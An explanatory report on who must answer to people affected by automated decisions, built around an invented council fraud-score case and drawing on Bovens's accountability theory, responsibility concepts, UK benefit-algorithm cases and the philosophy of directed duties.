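# Relational accountability for decisions delegated to automated systems

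## An automated decision, the people behind it and the person it affects

Relational accountability is the view that when an organisation hands a decision about a person to software, an identifiable person or body must still answer to the person affected for the outcome. Accountability here is a relation in which one party, the actor, must explain and justify its conduct to another, the forum, which can question the actor, judge its conduct and impose consequences. The subject draws on moral philosophy, law and the study of public administration, and has become more pressing as organisations delegate more decisions to machines.

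In this report, an automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines, whether or not a human signs it off. Lenders, employers, border agencies and welfare offices make such decisions. In *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, Roehl and Crompvoets (2025) studied four areas of Danish administration. In three of them (sickness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation), software made 70 to 80% of the decisions without a public servant stepping in.

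### An invented case

In an invented case, a council pays housing support to 40,000 people and buys a fraud score from a software firm to find the ones it is overpaying. The contract requires the score to catch at least 80% of overpaid claims and wrongly flag no more than 3% of correct ones. The council is overpaying 800 people, and the score catches 640 of them. It also flags 3% of the other 39,200, which is 1,176 people whose claims are correct.

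| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Paid correctly | 1,176 | 38,024 | 39,200 |
| Total | 1,816 | 38,184 | 40,000 |

So about 65% of the flags are wrong, even though the system meets its specification exactly. This happens because overpayment is rare. Wrongly flagging 3% of the 39,200 people who weren't overpaid produces more flags than correctly flagging 80% of the 800 who were. If one claimant in ten were overpaid, the same score would catch 3,200 people and wrongly flag 1,080, so only about a quarter of its flags would be wrong. The provider could also truthfully advertise that its score classifies nearly 97% of claimants correctly.

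An officer must approve each flag before the payment stops. She spends two minutes on each, about 60 hours in all, and approves every one. If she spent half an hour on each, the work would take 908 hours, close to six months of full-time work.

The proportions are realistic. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used an algorithm to pick housing benefit claims for review, after a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment. In three years of real use, that fell to one in three, according to figures that a campaign group obtained and published in Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) put the number of people wrongly investigated at more than 200,000. The DWP's flags led to intrusive reviews,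 whereas the invented council stops payment as soon as a claim is flagged.

One of the 1,176 is a care worker who lives alone. A third firm, which sells household records to the provider, still lists a former lodger at her address, and the score treats his wages as income she has hidden. Her support stops. She phones the council and asks why. The officer tells her that the system rated her claim as high risk, but cannot see what produced the rating and suggests that she try the provider. The helpdesk there says that the provider only supplies a score, that the council chose to stop the payment, and that the provider's contract is with the council. She phones the council again, and a different member of staff promises to raise the matter with the provider. Although nobody has lied to her, her support is still stopped and she has not been told why.

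The case involves five parties. The council is the deploying organisation, the body that uses the system to make decisions about people. The software firm is the provider, and the claimant is the affected person. The other two are the data supplier and the approving officer. The claimant has never heard of the data supplier, though the supplier's record started the process.

In June 2026 the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported on an anti-fraud scheme at the tax authority, HMRC, that wrongly stripped 23,000 families of child benefit. The data falsely showed that the families had emigrated, and a shortage of experienced staff had led HMRC to drop a check against payroll records, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026). The auditors still thought HMRC was right to look for innovative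 solutions, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026). The false data mattered as much as it did partly because HMRC had dropped a check that might have exposed it, so even an error that starts in the data is rarely due to the data alone.

### From advice to decision without review

Roehl and Crompvoets describe a continuum in how much software contributes to a decision. At one end, the system displays data to a public servant or suggests the next procedural step. Further along, it suggests a decision, and at the far end it makes the decision itself. The council could use its fraud score at any of these points. Staff could consult the score as one item in a file, use it to choose which files to read, or treat it as a recommendation to stop payment, as they do in the invented case. The council could also let the system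 stop payments overnight without anyone checking.

According to *Humanwashing* (2026), levels of automation usually differ in whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human contribution, and whether the human has to ask for it. An officer who reads the file and notes her own view before she sees the score is doing a different job from one who opens a file already marked "high risk", though the records would show both as approvals. The degree of automation can also depend on the result. Palmiotto (2024) reports in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that Norway's immigration directorate fully automates some residency and citizenship applications only where the answer is yes, and that caseworkers assess the rest.

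Organisations have a reason to describe their systems as closer to giving advice than making decisions. In November 2026 the DWP was testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main UK working-age benefit, for review. Staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier a member of parliament had asked the department how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share of those referrals officials upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. The reply contained none of the figures. It may be accurate, but it shows why the description matters, because a system that makes no referrals has no referral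 error rate to report.

The UK Home Office defended its visa tool in much the same way. From 2015 to 2020 the tool sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers scrutinised higher-risk applicants more closely. Facing a legal challenge, the department argued that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Palmiotto counters that sorting can itself violate rights. She also discusses a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, in which a bank had refused credit based on a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Although the bank formally made the decision, the court treated the scoring as an automated decision because it played a "determining role". Palmiotto warns that this was an easy case, because there was evidence that the bank exercised no real discretion, and that the test will be harder to apply elsewhere.

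The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, treats a decision as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it asks for a reviewer who understands the system's logic and limits, considers the relevant data, and has the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must also be able to influence the outcome and act in time to affect it, and must meet all these conditions every time. The council's officer, who spends two minutes on each file, has the authority and acts before the payment stops. But she doesn't understand the system well enough, and she almost certainly doesn't consider the relevant data. She approved all 1,816 files, which looks like what the regulator calls a "token gesture".

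In comments on the regulator's draft guidance, EPIC, an American privacy group, objected that rules limited to decisions without meaningful human involvement leave a loophole for people who simply act on the machine's conclusion. The five tests partly close it if organisations apply them honestly. But in its impact assessment for the draft, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The definition of an automated decision adopted above avoids the loophole because it covers the council's stops whether or not the officer signs them.

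### What "responsible" can mean

Several people can give true but seemingly conflicting answers about who is responsible for the stopped payment, because "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship, because his drinking caused it. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. Courts then held him responsible, meaning that he had to bear the legal consequences. The captain always maintained that the winter storms were responsible, which is grammatically correct because a storm can be a cause.

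Software can also be causally responsible for a result. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI and suggests a test for causal responsibility: a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The stale record, the score and the officer's approval all meet this test, and the former lodger's failure to update his address probably does too. Even if he helped cause the claimant's trouble, he had no duty to her in the matter, did nothing blameworthy, and owes her neither money nor an explanation.

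Role responsibility is the set of tasks and duties that come with a position. The council's head of benefits has a duty to see that payments are right, even when every payment is right and there is nothing to explain or compensate. Porter and colleagues add that organisations should assign roles that are practically achievable and do not conflict with the holder's other tasks. A duty to catch the score's mistakes at two minutes a file does not meet that standard.

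Blameworthiness requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility require a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The officer caused the stop, but she did not know how often the flags were wrong, and her workload left her little freedom to act otherwise. The case for blaming a manager who knew the figures and set the workload anyway is much stronger. A person can also be blameworthy when nobody is worse off. If the officer approves one of the 640 correct flags without opening the file, she is still at fault for being careless, even though the result is right.

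Liability is a legal duty to compensate or bear a penalty, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The standard example is vicarious liability, where an employer pays for an employee's civil wrong. *What's my role?* (2024) describes this as liability without causal contribution. Porter and colleagues list causation as a condition of liability, but they treat vicarious liability as a way of attributing one person's wrong to another, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. It matters more to the claimant that a party can meet its liability without explaining what happened. If the council settled her claim with a payment and no admission, she would still not know about the lodger.

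Answerability means being open to a legitimate demand for one's reasons. The philosopher Antony Duff separates it from blame in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) with an example. You come home to find your parked car damaged, and I tell you that I drove into it. I may have swerved to avoid a child, or my steering may have failed although I maintain the car properly. Either explanation would clear me of blame, but I have to offer one, and you could fairly criticise me if I shrugged and walked off. Likewise, the council may have a good answer for the claimant if the system worked exactly to specification, but it still has to give that answer. The analogy holds only if the stop was the council's own act, as the collision was the driver's, and both the provider's helpdesk and the council's staff talk as though it were somebody else's.

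Accountability adds a way to demand the answer and act on it. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* contrasts everyday practices of praise and blame with accountability frameworks, in which a group or institution uses rules to reward or sanction conduct. Suppose the head of benefits reports every quarter to a council audit committee that can question and discipline her. She is accountable even if she is blameless. But she gives her account to the committee without the claimant present.

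Conversely, the council may owe the claimant its reasons even though no body can make it give them. A truthful answer can also be inadequate. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), Loi and Spielkamp imagine a public official who ranks job candidates with software she does not realise is unsuited to the task. She sincerely reports that the rating was the best method available to her. They argue that no reasonable person should accept this as a satisfactory reason, and that blaming or punishing her would not provide one. The council gives the same kind of answer if it tells the claimant, "The system rated your claim high risk."

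People without philosophical training also distinguish these senses, though not always as a philosopher would. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), an experiment about bail decisions, found that participants assigned tasks, authority and obligations more to humans than to AI systems, but assigned causation, blame and liability to both about equally. If the claimant reacts the same way, she will direct much of her anger at the software, the only part of the chain that can neither owe her a reason nor restore her payment.

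Most of these distinctions concern what someone is responsible *for*. Porter and colleagues base their framework on the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", and note that responsibility *to* others is only implicit in it. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) discusses, puts responsibility to others first and treats responsibility as continuing duties of care within particular relationships. The claimant's complaint is about responsibility to her. She can accept that software makes mistakes, but she cannot get anyone to accept that they have to deal with her.

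The council, the officer, the provider and the data supplier might each have to answer to this claimant. They might have to answer for the stale record, the two-minute approvals, the stop itself, or the decision to buy the score. The reason might be what a party caused, the position it holds, what the law requires, or the claimant's dependence on the payment. Who must answer depends on what they must answer for and why. The stale record was an accident, and its supplier may not have known it was wrong. But the 3% was a contract term that someone at the council agreed to in advance, and that person could easily have calculated that it would fall on more than a thousand people whose claims were in order.

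## Accountability as a relation between the one who answers and the one who may ask

The care worker has asked both the council and the provider why her support stopped, and neither accepts that it has to tell her. Much of the writing on accountability for algorithms starts from a definition that would count this as a failure, however good the two organisations' records are. Mark Bovens set out the definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) because he wanted to know whether the European Union had the "accountability deficits" its critics alleged, and people used "accountability" too loosely for anyone to check. He narrowed the word to the relation described above, in which an actor must account for its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences.

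The actor can be a person or an organisation, so the officer, the head of benefits and the council itself all qualify. The obligation can come from law or custom, or an organisation can impose it on itself, for example by commissioning a voluntary audit. But an actor that feels free to give any account it likes, or none, falls outside the definition. The actor must justify its conduct as well as explain it. The council explains the stop when it tells the claimant that her claim scored as high risk. To justify the stop, it would have to defend acting on a score whose flags are wrong about 65% of the time. The forum must be a particular person or body, such as a manager, a journalist, a court or a parliament.

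Bovens divides the encounter into three stages: information, debate and judgement. Suppose the head of benefits reports to the council's audit committee that her team stopped 1,816 payments this quarter and that an officer approved every flag. A committee member asks how long officers spend on each file, and she has to answer that they spend two minutes. The committee may then judge this too little and order her to change the procedure, or discipline her.

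Scholars disagree about whether the last step is necessary. Some consider reporting and debate enough for accountability. Bovens thinks the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody imposes them, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He writes "consequences" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but are often good at getting people redress. An ombudsman's findings go to parliament, which can press the minister, who can press the agency. But Bovens also counts the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras as a consequence, and if embarrassment is enough, the test becomes rather easy to pass.

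The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required England's property holders to render a count of what they possessed, and people came to expect rulers to account to their subjects only much later. Housing support still works partly in the older direction, with the claimant accounting to the council. She has to declare her household and income, and the council can question her, judge her answers and stop her money. In a sense the fraud score is a tool for holding her to account, but the council used it badly even for that, because it imposed the consequences without asking her anything first.

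### A log, a letter and a complaints line

Suppose the council publishes a log of every flag, with the score, the date and the officer's decision. Bovens regards such openness as a precondition for accountability, since a forum needs information, but publishing the log doesn't oblige any particular forum to look at it. The claimant could find her entry and still have nobody to ask about it.

The council might instead send her a letter saying that the system found an undeclared adult at her address. This would help her a great deal, because she would finally learn that the lodger was the issue. But if she cannot reply that he moved out, there is no debate, and the letter is what Bovens calls "a monologue without engagement".

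A complaints line lets her reply, and the person who answers may listen carefully, ask good questions and agree that the record is wrong. But if that person cannot restore the payment, and nobody who can has to read the complaint, the process stops before any consequence. An ombudsman may have no more formal power than the person on the phone, but an ombudsman's finding reaches people who can act on it and who will have to explain themselves if they don't.

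Consultation is harder to classify. The council could have invited tenants' groups to comment on the score before buying it. Bovens calls this participation rather than accountability, because the groups would be contributing to a decision instead of examining one already made. He admits that the distinction is hard to draw in practice, since people who expect to be questioned later often change their plans beforehand. A manager who expected to defend the 3% to the people it affected might not have signed the contract.

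### Why an algorithm cannot be accountable

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) traces much of the confusion about accountability to two uses of the word. In the first, which is especially common in American debate, accountability is a virtue, and calling an agency accountable means that it is open, fair and responsive. British, Australian, Canadian and continental European scholars more often mean a mechanism through which a forum can call an actor to account. Accountability as a virtue has obvious rhetorical appeal. Bovens cites a survey that found the word in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. Most of these bills hardly used the word again, let alone defined it.

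An organisation can have the virtue of accountability without the mechanism. A conscientious council might test the score every month and phone each claimant before stopping a payment, even though nobody could make it do so. Claimants would be treated well, but that could change if a new manager cut the budget for phone calls. Bovens thinks that each concept needs the other, because a forum cannot judge conduct without standards of good conduct, and those standards have little effect if nobody can hold officials to them.

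The phrase "accountable algorithm" fits neither concept. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) traces the mistake to a "grammatical illusion" in the term "algorithmic accountability". The term ought to mean that the people who build and run algorithms answer to those whom the algorithms affect. Readers easily come to treat accountability as a feature of the software, so publishing an account of how it works seems to be enough. The provider could publish every line of its code without giving the claimant anyone to complain to.

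Deborah Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, argues that an algorithm cannot be the actor because it cannot have beliefs or obligations, explain its behaviour, respond to interrogation or face consequences. Language models can now produce an explanation and answer follow-up questions about it, so part of this list is out of date. The council could put a chatbot on its helpline that discussed the claimant's file fluently, but the chatbot would have no obligation to answer her and would face no consequences for a bad answer.

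### Who answers to whom in the council case

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that its co-author Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. It draws on Bovens to identify four things that any accountability scheme must settle: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The last covers what the actor owes the forum, which might be an explanation, answers to questions or submission to a judgement. The table applies these four to the council case.

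| Who | For what | To whom | Under which circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council | Stopping the payment because of a score | The claimant | When she asks, it owes her its reasons, a chance to dispute them, and her money if they turn out to be wrong |
| The head of benefits | Two-minute approvals | The audit committee | Every quarter, she owes a report and answers to members' questions |
| The provider | How it built and tested the score | The council | As the contract requires, it owes test results and repairs |
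| The data supplier | The record of the lodger | The provider | When someone disputes a record, it owes a check and a correction |

The last three relationships could all work smoothly without the claimant ever hearing of them. The first is the one she lacks.

The choice of actor is less obvious than the table suggests. Cooper and colleagues note that it need not be whoever caused the harm. A scheme can choose someone for their ability to explain or to pay, or for their position in the hierarchy. Bovens lists four strategies a forum can use with a large organisation. It can address the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each individual in proportion to what that person did. Addressing the whole organisation serves the claimant best, since she cannot find out who handled her file. For discipline, it is much fairer to address individuals according to their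 contribution, because the officer and the manager who set the officer's workload are not equally to blame.

Cooper and colleagues connect Bovens's scheme to moral philosophy. They hold that being blameworthy for a harm is almost always enough to make someone an accountable actor, and that being harmed by blameworthy action is almost always enough to give someone a place in the forum. The claimant would therefore have a place if the council was at fault, but she needs to ask in order to find out whether it was. A rule that admitted only victims of proven wrongdoing would require her to know the answer before she could ask. Cooper and colleagues give only a sufficient condition, so they don't rule out a broader entitlement to ask, but they don't establish one either.

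Letting the claimant judge is also a problem. If the forum passes judgement and she is the forum, she is the judge in her own case, and some of the 640 people whom the council really was overpaying would no doubt find its reasons unconvincing too. Bovens's treatment of ombudsmen suggests a solution, because there one body investigates and another imposes consequences. The claimant could have the right to ask and to dispute the answer, while an independent body decided whether the answer was good enough.

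### When the actor denies owing an answer

All this assumes that the actor accepts the obligation. Johnson considers a manufacturer that releases chemicals into the local water supply. Residents demand to know what the chemicals are, and the company refuses because no law requires it to tell them. On Bovens's definition, she argues, the company would not be accountable, because it doesn't share the residents' belief that it owes them an explanation. An actor could then never *defy* accountability, since refusing to answer would show that it wasn't accountable in the first place. This is a little unfair to Bovens, whose definition depends on whether the actor has an obligation. But he also writes that the actor must feel obliged, and her objection has force where no formal duty exists.

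Johnson proposes treating accountability as a social practice in which people call for explanations, listen to them, question them and impose sanctions, all against a background of shared norms. Such a practice can be well established or still developing. When Volkswagen's emissions fraud came to light, regulators, customers and Volkswagen itself all agreed that the company owed an explanation. In less settled areas, a demand may get no response at first but still help create the belief that one is due. Even evasive answers can strengthen that belief. A company that responds to complaints about pollution with a report on its charitable work still concedes that the public may expect a report.

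Johnson's comparison with a collapsed bridge shows what a mature practice looks like. Investigators who trace the collapse to one beam can ask whether the maker met the manufacturing standard, whether the engineers calculated the load correctly, whether the builders installed the beam properly, and whether someone let too much traffic across. Each question has a norm and a party who should have followed it. Johnson found few comparable norms for choosing training data or deciding when a model is accurate enough to use. If the council's auditors objected that wrongly flagging 3% of correct claims was too many, they would struggle to name the standard it broke. The UK regulator's draft tests for meaningful human involvement are an attempt to supply such a norm for the officer's review, but not for the score.

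Johnson's account explains better than Bovens's how accountability comes about, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular person has it. The claimant's phone calls may be helping to create a practice in which councils explain their fraud scores, but that practice may not develop in time to help her pay this month's rent.

### A regulator that is too easily satisfied

A forum can also have undisputed authority but ask the wrong questions. Suppose the law required the provider to report its test results to a regulator every year. The provider could truthfully report accuracy of nearly 97%, and the regulator could check the arithmetic and approve the system. Both would have complied with the law, but the score would wrongly flag about a thousand more people the next year.

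Metcalf and colleagues ask what makes a forum, such as a regulator, keep pressing an actor, and to whom the forum itself answers. Developers know their systems best, so regulators come to depend on them to define and measure the harm. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same argument, describes the forum's interests gradually shifting towards those of the actors it oversees. It uses the term "legal endogeneity" for the way regulated organisations end up shaping the standards that are supposed to bind them. Metcalf and colleagues think this tends to happen when the relationship is between regulator and developer alone.

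Research on Dutch public agencies offers some evidence that a relationship can fully meet the definition without constraining anyone very much. Bovens summarises a study by Thomas Schillemans of the boards that oversee agencies operating at arm's length from ministers. The agencies' directors gave the boards plenty of information, discussed it with them and felt unable to ignore their judgement, so the relationship met every part of the definition. The boards asked difficult questions and gave advice that the directors took seriously, but they often "go native", in Bovens's phrase, and provided few checks on the agencies' power. The study did not concern software, and a board that advises an agency is closer to it than most regulators are to the bodies they regulate.

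Metcalf and colleagues would add a third party, the public, with power over the forum. They follow the philosopher John Dewey in defining a public as people who discover that they share a problem and organise around it. Tenants of Atlantic Towers in Brooklyn did this to oppose facial recognition in their homes. The 1,176 claimants would find it harder, because each knows only that her own payment stopped and cannot see that the others exist. Metcalf and colleagues concede that the people these systems harm most may be unable to organise.

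Metcalf and colleagues take American environmental law as their model for giving the public power. Developers of certain projects have to study the effects on water, air and wildlife before they can get a permit. Opponents who think the study inadequate can sue the agency that accepted it, which is easier than suing the developer, because a suit against a private company requires a more direct injury. The agency therefore has to consider more than whether the developer is satisfied. Metcalf and colleagues hope impact assessments for algorithms could have the same effect.

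### Group harms and individual plaintiffs

Metcalf and colleagues describe a difficulty with relying on courts. Machine learning systems judge a person by what happened to other people with similar data, so a flaw in the data harms a group. American federal courts, however, hear only plaintiffs who have standing. A plaintiff must show an injury, a link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a remedy the court could provide. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, the Supreme Court required the injury to be "concrete and particularized" and "actual or imminent". Later rulings held that neither fear of future harm nor a procedural violation alone was enough.

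Metcalf and colleagues give the example of a police force that uses facial recognition trained on racially biased data. The biased data leads to more false arrests among minority groups, but the usual remedy is for one person to sue over one false arrest. Robert Williams was able to sue the Detroit police in 2021 because they had wrongly arrested him. He asked for policy changes as well as compensation, so one person's lawsuit can include demands on behalf of others. Still, according to Metcalf and colleagues, no plaintiff could ask a court to reject the biased training data itself. Someone who only faces a higher risk of arrest because of that data has no grounds to sue.

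Class actions narrow the gap, since they let courts deal with what Metcalf and colleagues call the "statistical victim", though how to add up harms that are only probable remains unsettled. If the council were American, the 1,176 would probably have little trouble showing injury, because each has lost a payment, but they would have more trouble with proof. When a group of Black video makers sued YouTube over restrictions on their videos, they cited a Google researcher's complaint about biased filtering tools, but the court said it had no way of knowing whether YouTube used the same tools. Standing would be a bigger obstacle for the thousands of claimants whom the score has not yet flagged, and who might reasonably want a court to examine the score before it flags them.

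The proposed solution partly depends on the same standing doctrine that causes the problem. In *Lujan*, an environmental group sued the government, and the ruling narrowed the grounds for suing agencies. A new law could entitle people to see and challenge an algorithm's assessment, but if courts treat a breach of that right as a bare procedural violation, few people could enforce it. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that precedent makes new rights of this kind hard to establish. Their case for giving the public power over the forum still holds, but American courts, as the law stood in 2023, look like a weak means of achieving it.

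### People who delegated nothing

Bovens's terms "forum" and "actor" overlap with the older terms "principal" and "agent", but he points out that many forums are not principals. A court that reviews a minister's decision has delegated nothing to the minister, and a medical tribunal has delegated nothing to the doctor. Political scientists have long described democracy as a chain in which voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to officials, and each principal calls its agent to account. Bovens uses the same chain to describe political accountability, where the two pairs of terms largely match.

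In the claimant's case, the council's principals are its voters. If they know all about the score and like it because it is cheap and catches four out of five overpaid claims, then the council is a faithful agent, and under principal-agent theory the claimant has no ground for complaint. She has a vote too, but she cannot use it to find out about the lodger. Her demand rests on what the council did to her, so it would be just as strong if she had moved to the area last week and never voted there.

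So the relational definition covers cases that the older idea misses, but it leaves open who *ought* to be a forum. Bovens judges an arrangement by whether it strengthens popular control, prevents abuse of power and helps government to learn. An audit committee that reined in the head of benefits and got a better score built for next year could do well on all three while the claimant heard nothing. Bovens mentions that public inquiries can let victims voice their grievances, but he sets this aside as an indirect benefit that matters in special cases. The reason the claimant in particular may ask has to come from what the council owes her.

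### The cost of answering to everyone

Every new forum also takes up officials' time. Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, report that ministers and civil servants in politically sensitive fields sometimes spend up to half a normal working week debating details and individual incidents with parliament. They call it accountability overload when the demands take an extraordinary amount of time and energy, when the criteria contradict each other, or when the standards go far beyond good practice in comparable bodies or tempt people to game them. The more of these features a system has, the more likely it is to defeat its purpose. They based this definition on officials' complaints, which they took at face value, and did not measure how common overload is.

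The temptation to game standards is the most worrying of these for the claimant. Researchers describe an "accountability trap", in which officials under constant scrutiny learn to satisfy their forums without doing their jobs any better. If the audit committee set a target of closing every complaint within five days, staff could meet it most quickly by sending everyone the same letter.

The objection about time is weaker than it looks in the council's case. If all 1,816 people whose payments stopped asked for an explanation, and each explanation took half an hour, the work would take no longer than a half-hour review of each flag would have taken before the payments stopped. Much of the time spent on explanations would go to checks that the council had skipped.

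An organisation can suffer from accountability overload and an accountability deficit at once, although Bovens and colleagues place them at opposite ends of a scale. The council might report to an audit committee, an external auditor, a data protection regulator and a government department, each with its own forms and deadlines, and still have no one whose job is to answer a claimant. Cutting two of those reports could free the time to create that job.

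Defensiveness is harder to deal with. Bovens suggests that people learn from being held to account only when the process is relatively safe for everyone involved, and that citizen panels and outside reviews tend to teach officials more than political scrutiny does. But these panels and reviews also have the least power over officials. One way to ease this conflict is to let a forum amend decisions without punishing anyone, which still meets Bovens's definition of accountability. An officer who could lose her job over a wrong approval has good reason to hide that she spent two minutes on the file, but she can safely admit it if the worst that can happen is that the claimant is repaid.

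## What is owed to the person affected

Suppose the council finds that someone in its finance office mistakenly paid the software firm twice for the same month. Taxpayers have reason to be annoyed, and the care worker is one of them, but she has no better claim to an apology than anyone else in the area. She does have a better claim to one for her stopped support, because the council did that to her. A neighbour could be just as angry about it, but on her behalf.

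Philosophers describe this as the difference between doing wrong and wronging someone. Someone who cuts down a redwood for fun seems to do wrong without wronging anyone in particular. A directed duty is one owed to a particular person, and breaking it wrongs that person. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, gives the example of a promise to help a friend, Stephanie, move house. Breaking the promise wrongs her. An arsonist who burned down her house would wrong her too, even if they had never met, so people can owe each other duties without any contract or earlier dealings. That matters to the claimant, who has no contract with the provider and has never heard of the data supplier.

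The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues in *The Moral Nexus* (2019) that every moral duty, like a promise, corresponds to a claim that another person holds. The claim explains both why the duty binds and why that person may resent a breach. A duty to spare the redwood is hard to fit into this view, since nobody obvious holds the claim. Jonker adds that such a duty would bind as firmly as a promise, so directed duties cannot be distinguished by the fact that they bind. The claimant's complaint is a clear case of a claim whether or not Wallace is right. But if he is right, the council owes each of the 40,000 people it scores a duty to check flags carefully, and the head of benefits cannot discharge that duty just by satisfying the audit committee.

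### Claims, demands, blame and repair

Joel Feinberg argued that the claimant, unlike her angry neighbour, can claim what she is owed. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can claim *that* the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones can claim the money. In the same way, the neighbour can write to the council that it ought to restore the support, while the claimant can claim the support itself. Jonker accepts the distinction but thinks it only renames the claimant's special position and doesn't specify what she may do in it.

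On Stephen Darwall's account, the care worker may make a demand of the council. He calls her authority "second-personal" because one person exercises it by addressing another. In an example from his book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), somebody is standing on your foot. You could tell him that you are in pain and that the world would be better with less pain in it, which is a reason for any passer-by to help you. Or you could tell him to get off your foot. That demand presupposes that you are entitled to make it, and that he has to answer to you if he ignores it. The care worker's phone call is a demand of this kind, rather than a report that evictions are bad for the town.

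Jonker objects that other people may make demands too, and sometimes should, especially when the victim is too timid to speak up or doesn't know what has happened. An advice charity that demanded repayment for all 1,176 claimants would not be overstepping. Darwall also describes the authority as discretionary, which suggests that the claimant is special because she can let the council off. But some duties remain even if the other person consents to their breach. Enslaving someone plainly wrongs them, yet nobody may do it even with the person's consent.

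This objection matters in practice. The council could add a box to its application form saying "I agree to automated decisions without an explanation", and people who need help with the rent would tick it. If owing the duty to claimants meant only that they could waive it, ticking the box would end the duty. Jonker's point about enslavement is that people under pressure are prone to sign away protections they need, so there is sometimes good moral reason not to let them.

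A related proposal is that the wronged person has special standing to blame. Here too, bystanders seem able to do the same. If I tell you over coffee that I promised to help Stephanie today but would rather keep talking, you can say everything to me that Stephanie could. And if Stephanie constantly breaks her own promises, she may be in no position to blame me, but I still owe her my help. Some of the 640 people whom the council was overpaying had presumably hidden income from it. They might be poorly placed to complain about carelessness with facts, but the council still owes them a fair decision.

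P. F. Strawson separated the resentment of the person wronged from the indignation that others feel on her behalf. Jonker agrees that the feelings differ, but thinks that pointing to them labels the difference without explaining it. His own Repair Theory concerns what happens after the wrong. The person wronged is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and she has the power to forgive independently of what anyone else does.

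An apology has to be addressed to the person who was wronged. Suppose the head of benefits tells the audit committee that she is sorry about the 1,176 wrongly stopped payments, and the local paper prints her words. The care worker may read them, but nobody has apologised to her. The committee can accept the report, but it can't forgive the council for what happened to somebody else. Jonker thinks this matters because a person who breaks a duty also fails to show the other person that her interests count. An apology made to her comes as close as possible to repairing that failure, closer than a refund paid without comment.

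The Repair Theory also explains why reasons come early in the process. According to Jonker, the usual exchange after an apparent wrong includes excuses and justifications as well as apologies. The council cannot sincerely apologise for the lodger's record until it has looked for that record, and the claimant cannot tell whether to expect an apology until she has heard the council's side. The theory doesn't specify the content of the duty. Jonker treats why someone owes a duty to one person rather than another as a separate question, and his theory would work equally well whether the council owed her reasons, accuracy or only politeness.

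### A duty to consider her properly

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, offer one account of the content. They argue that people who make decisions about others owe them duties of consideration, which concern how the decision-maker reaches the decision as well as how it turns out. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who makes a high-stakes decision about another person owes that person due consideration.
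2. Due consideration is partly about evidence. The decision-maker must care about accuracy, must not ignore available evidence, and must not rely on evidence that it is morally wrong to use.
3. It is also practical. The decision-maker must use an acceptable rule for getting from the evidence to a decision, and sometimes must consider the person as an agent, someone who acts and chooses.
4. A decision-maker who relies on an opaque system can fail in these duties, because nobody may know what evidence the system used or how it used it.
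5. So using an opaque system sometimes wrongs the person it is used on, which is a weighty reason against using it.

The council fails on both the evidence and the practical side. The care worker had declared that she lived alone, and the officer had two minutes to weigh that declaration against a score. The council also chose to stop payments based on flags that are right only about 35% of the time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) uses the term "inductive risk" for the risk of error that a decision-maker accepts when acting on a prediction, and describes setting its level as an ethical decision. The software can estimate how likely an overpayment is, but that estimate doesn't establish that 35% is enough to justify taking away somebody's rent money, and quite possibly nobody at the council asked whether it was.

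Most of the dispute is likely to be about step 4. A council could try to meet its duties in advance by testing an opaque score for accuracy, checking that ethnicity doesn't affect it and setting a cautious threshold. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and patients rarely feel that this shows a lack of consideration. This defence seems right within limits, and the word "sometimes" in the conclusion leaves room for it. But these tests concern the 40,000 as a group, and would not have led anyone at the council to compare the care worker's declaration with the lodger's record.

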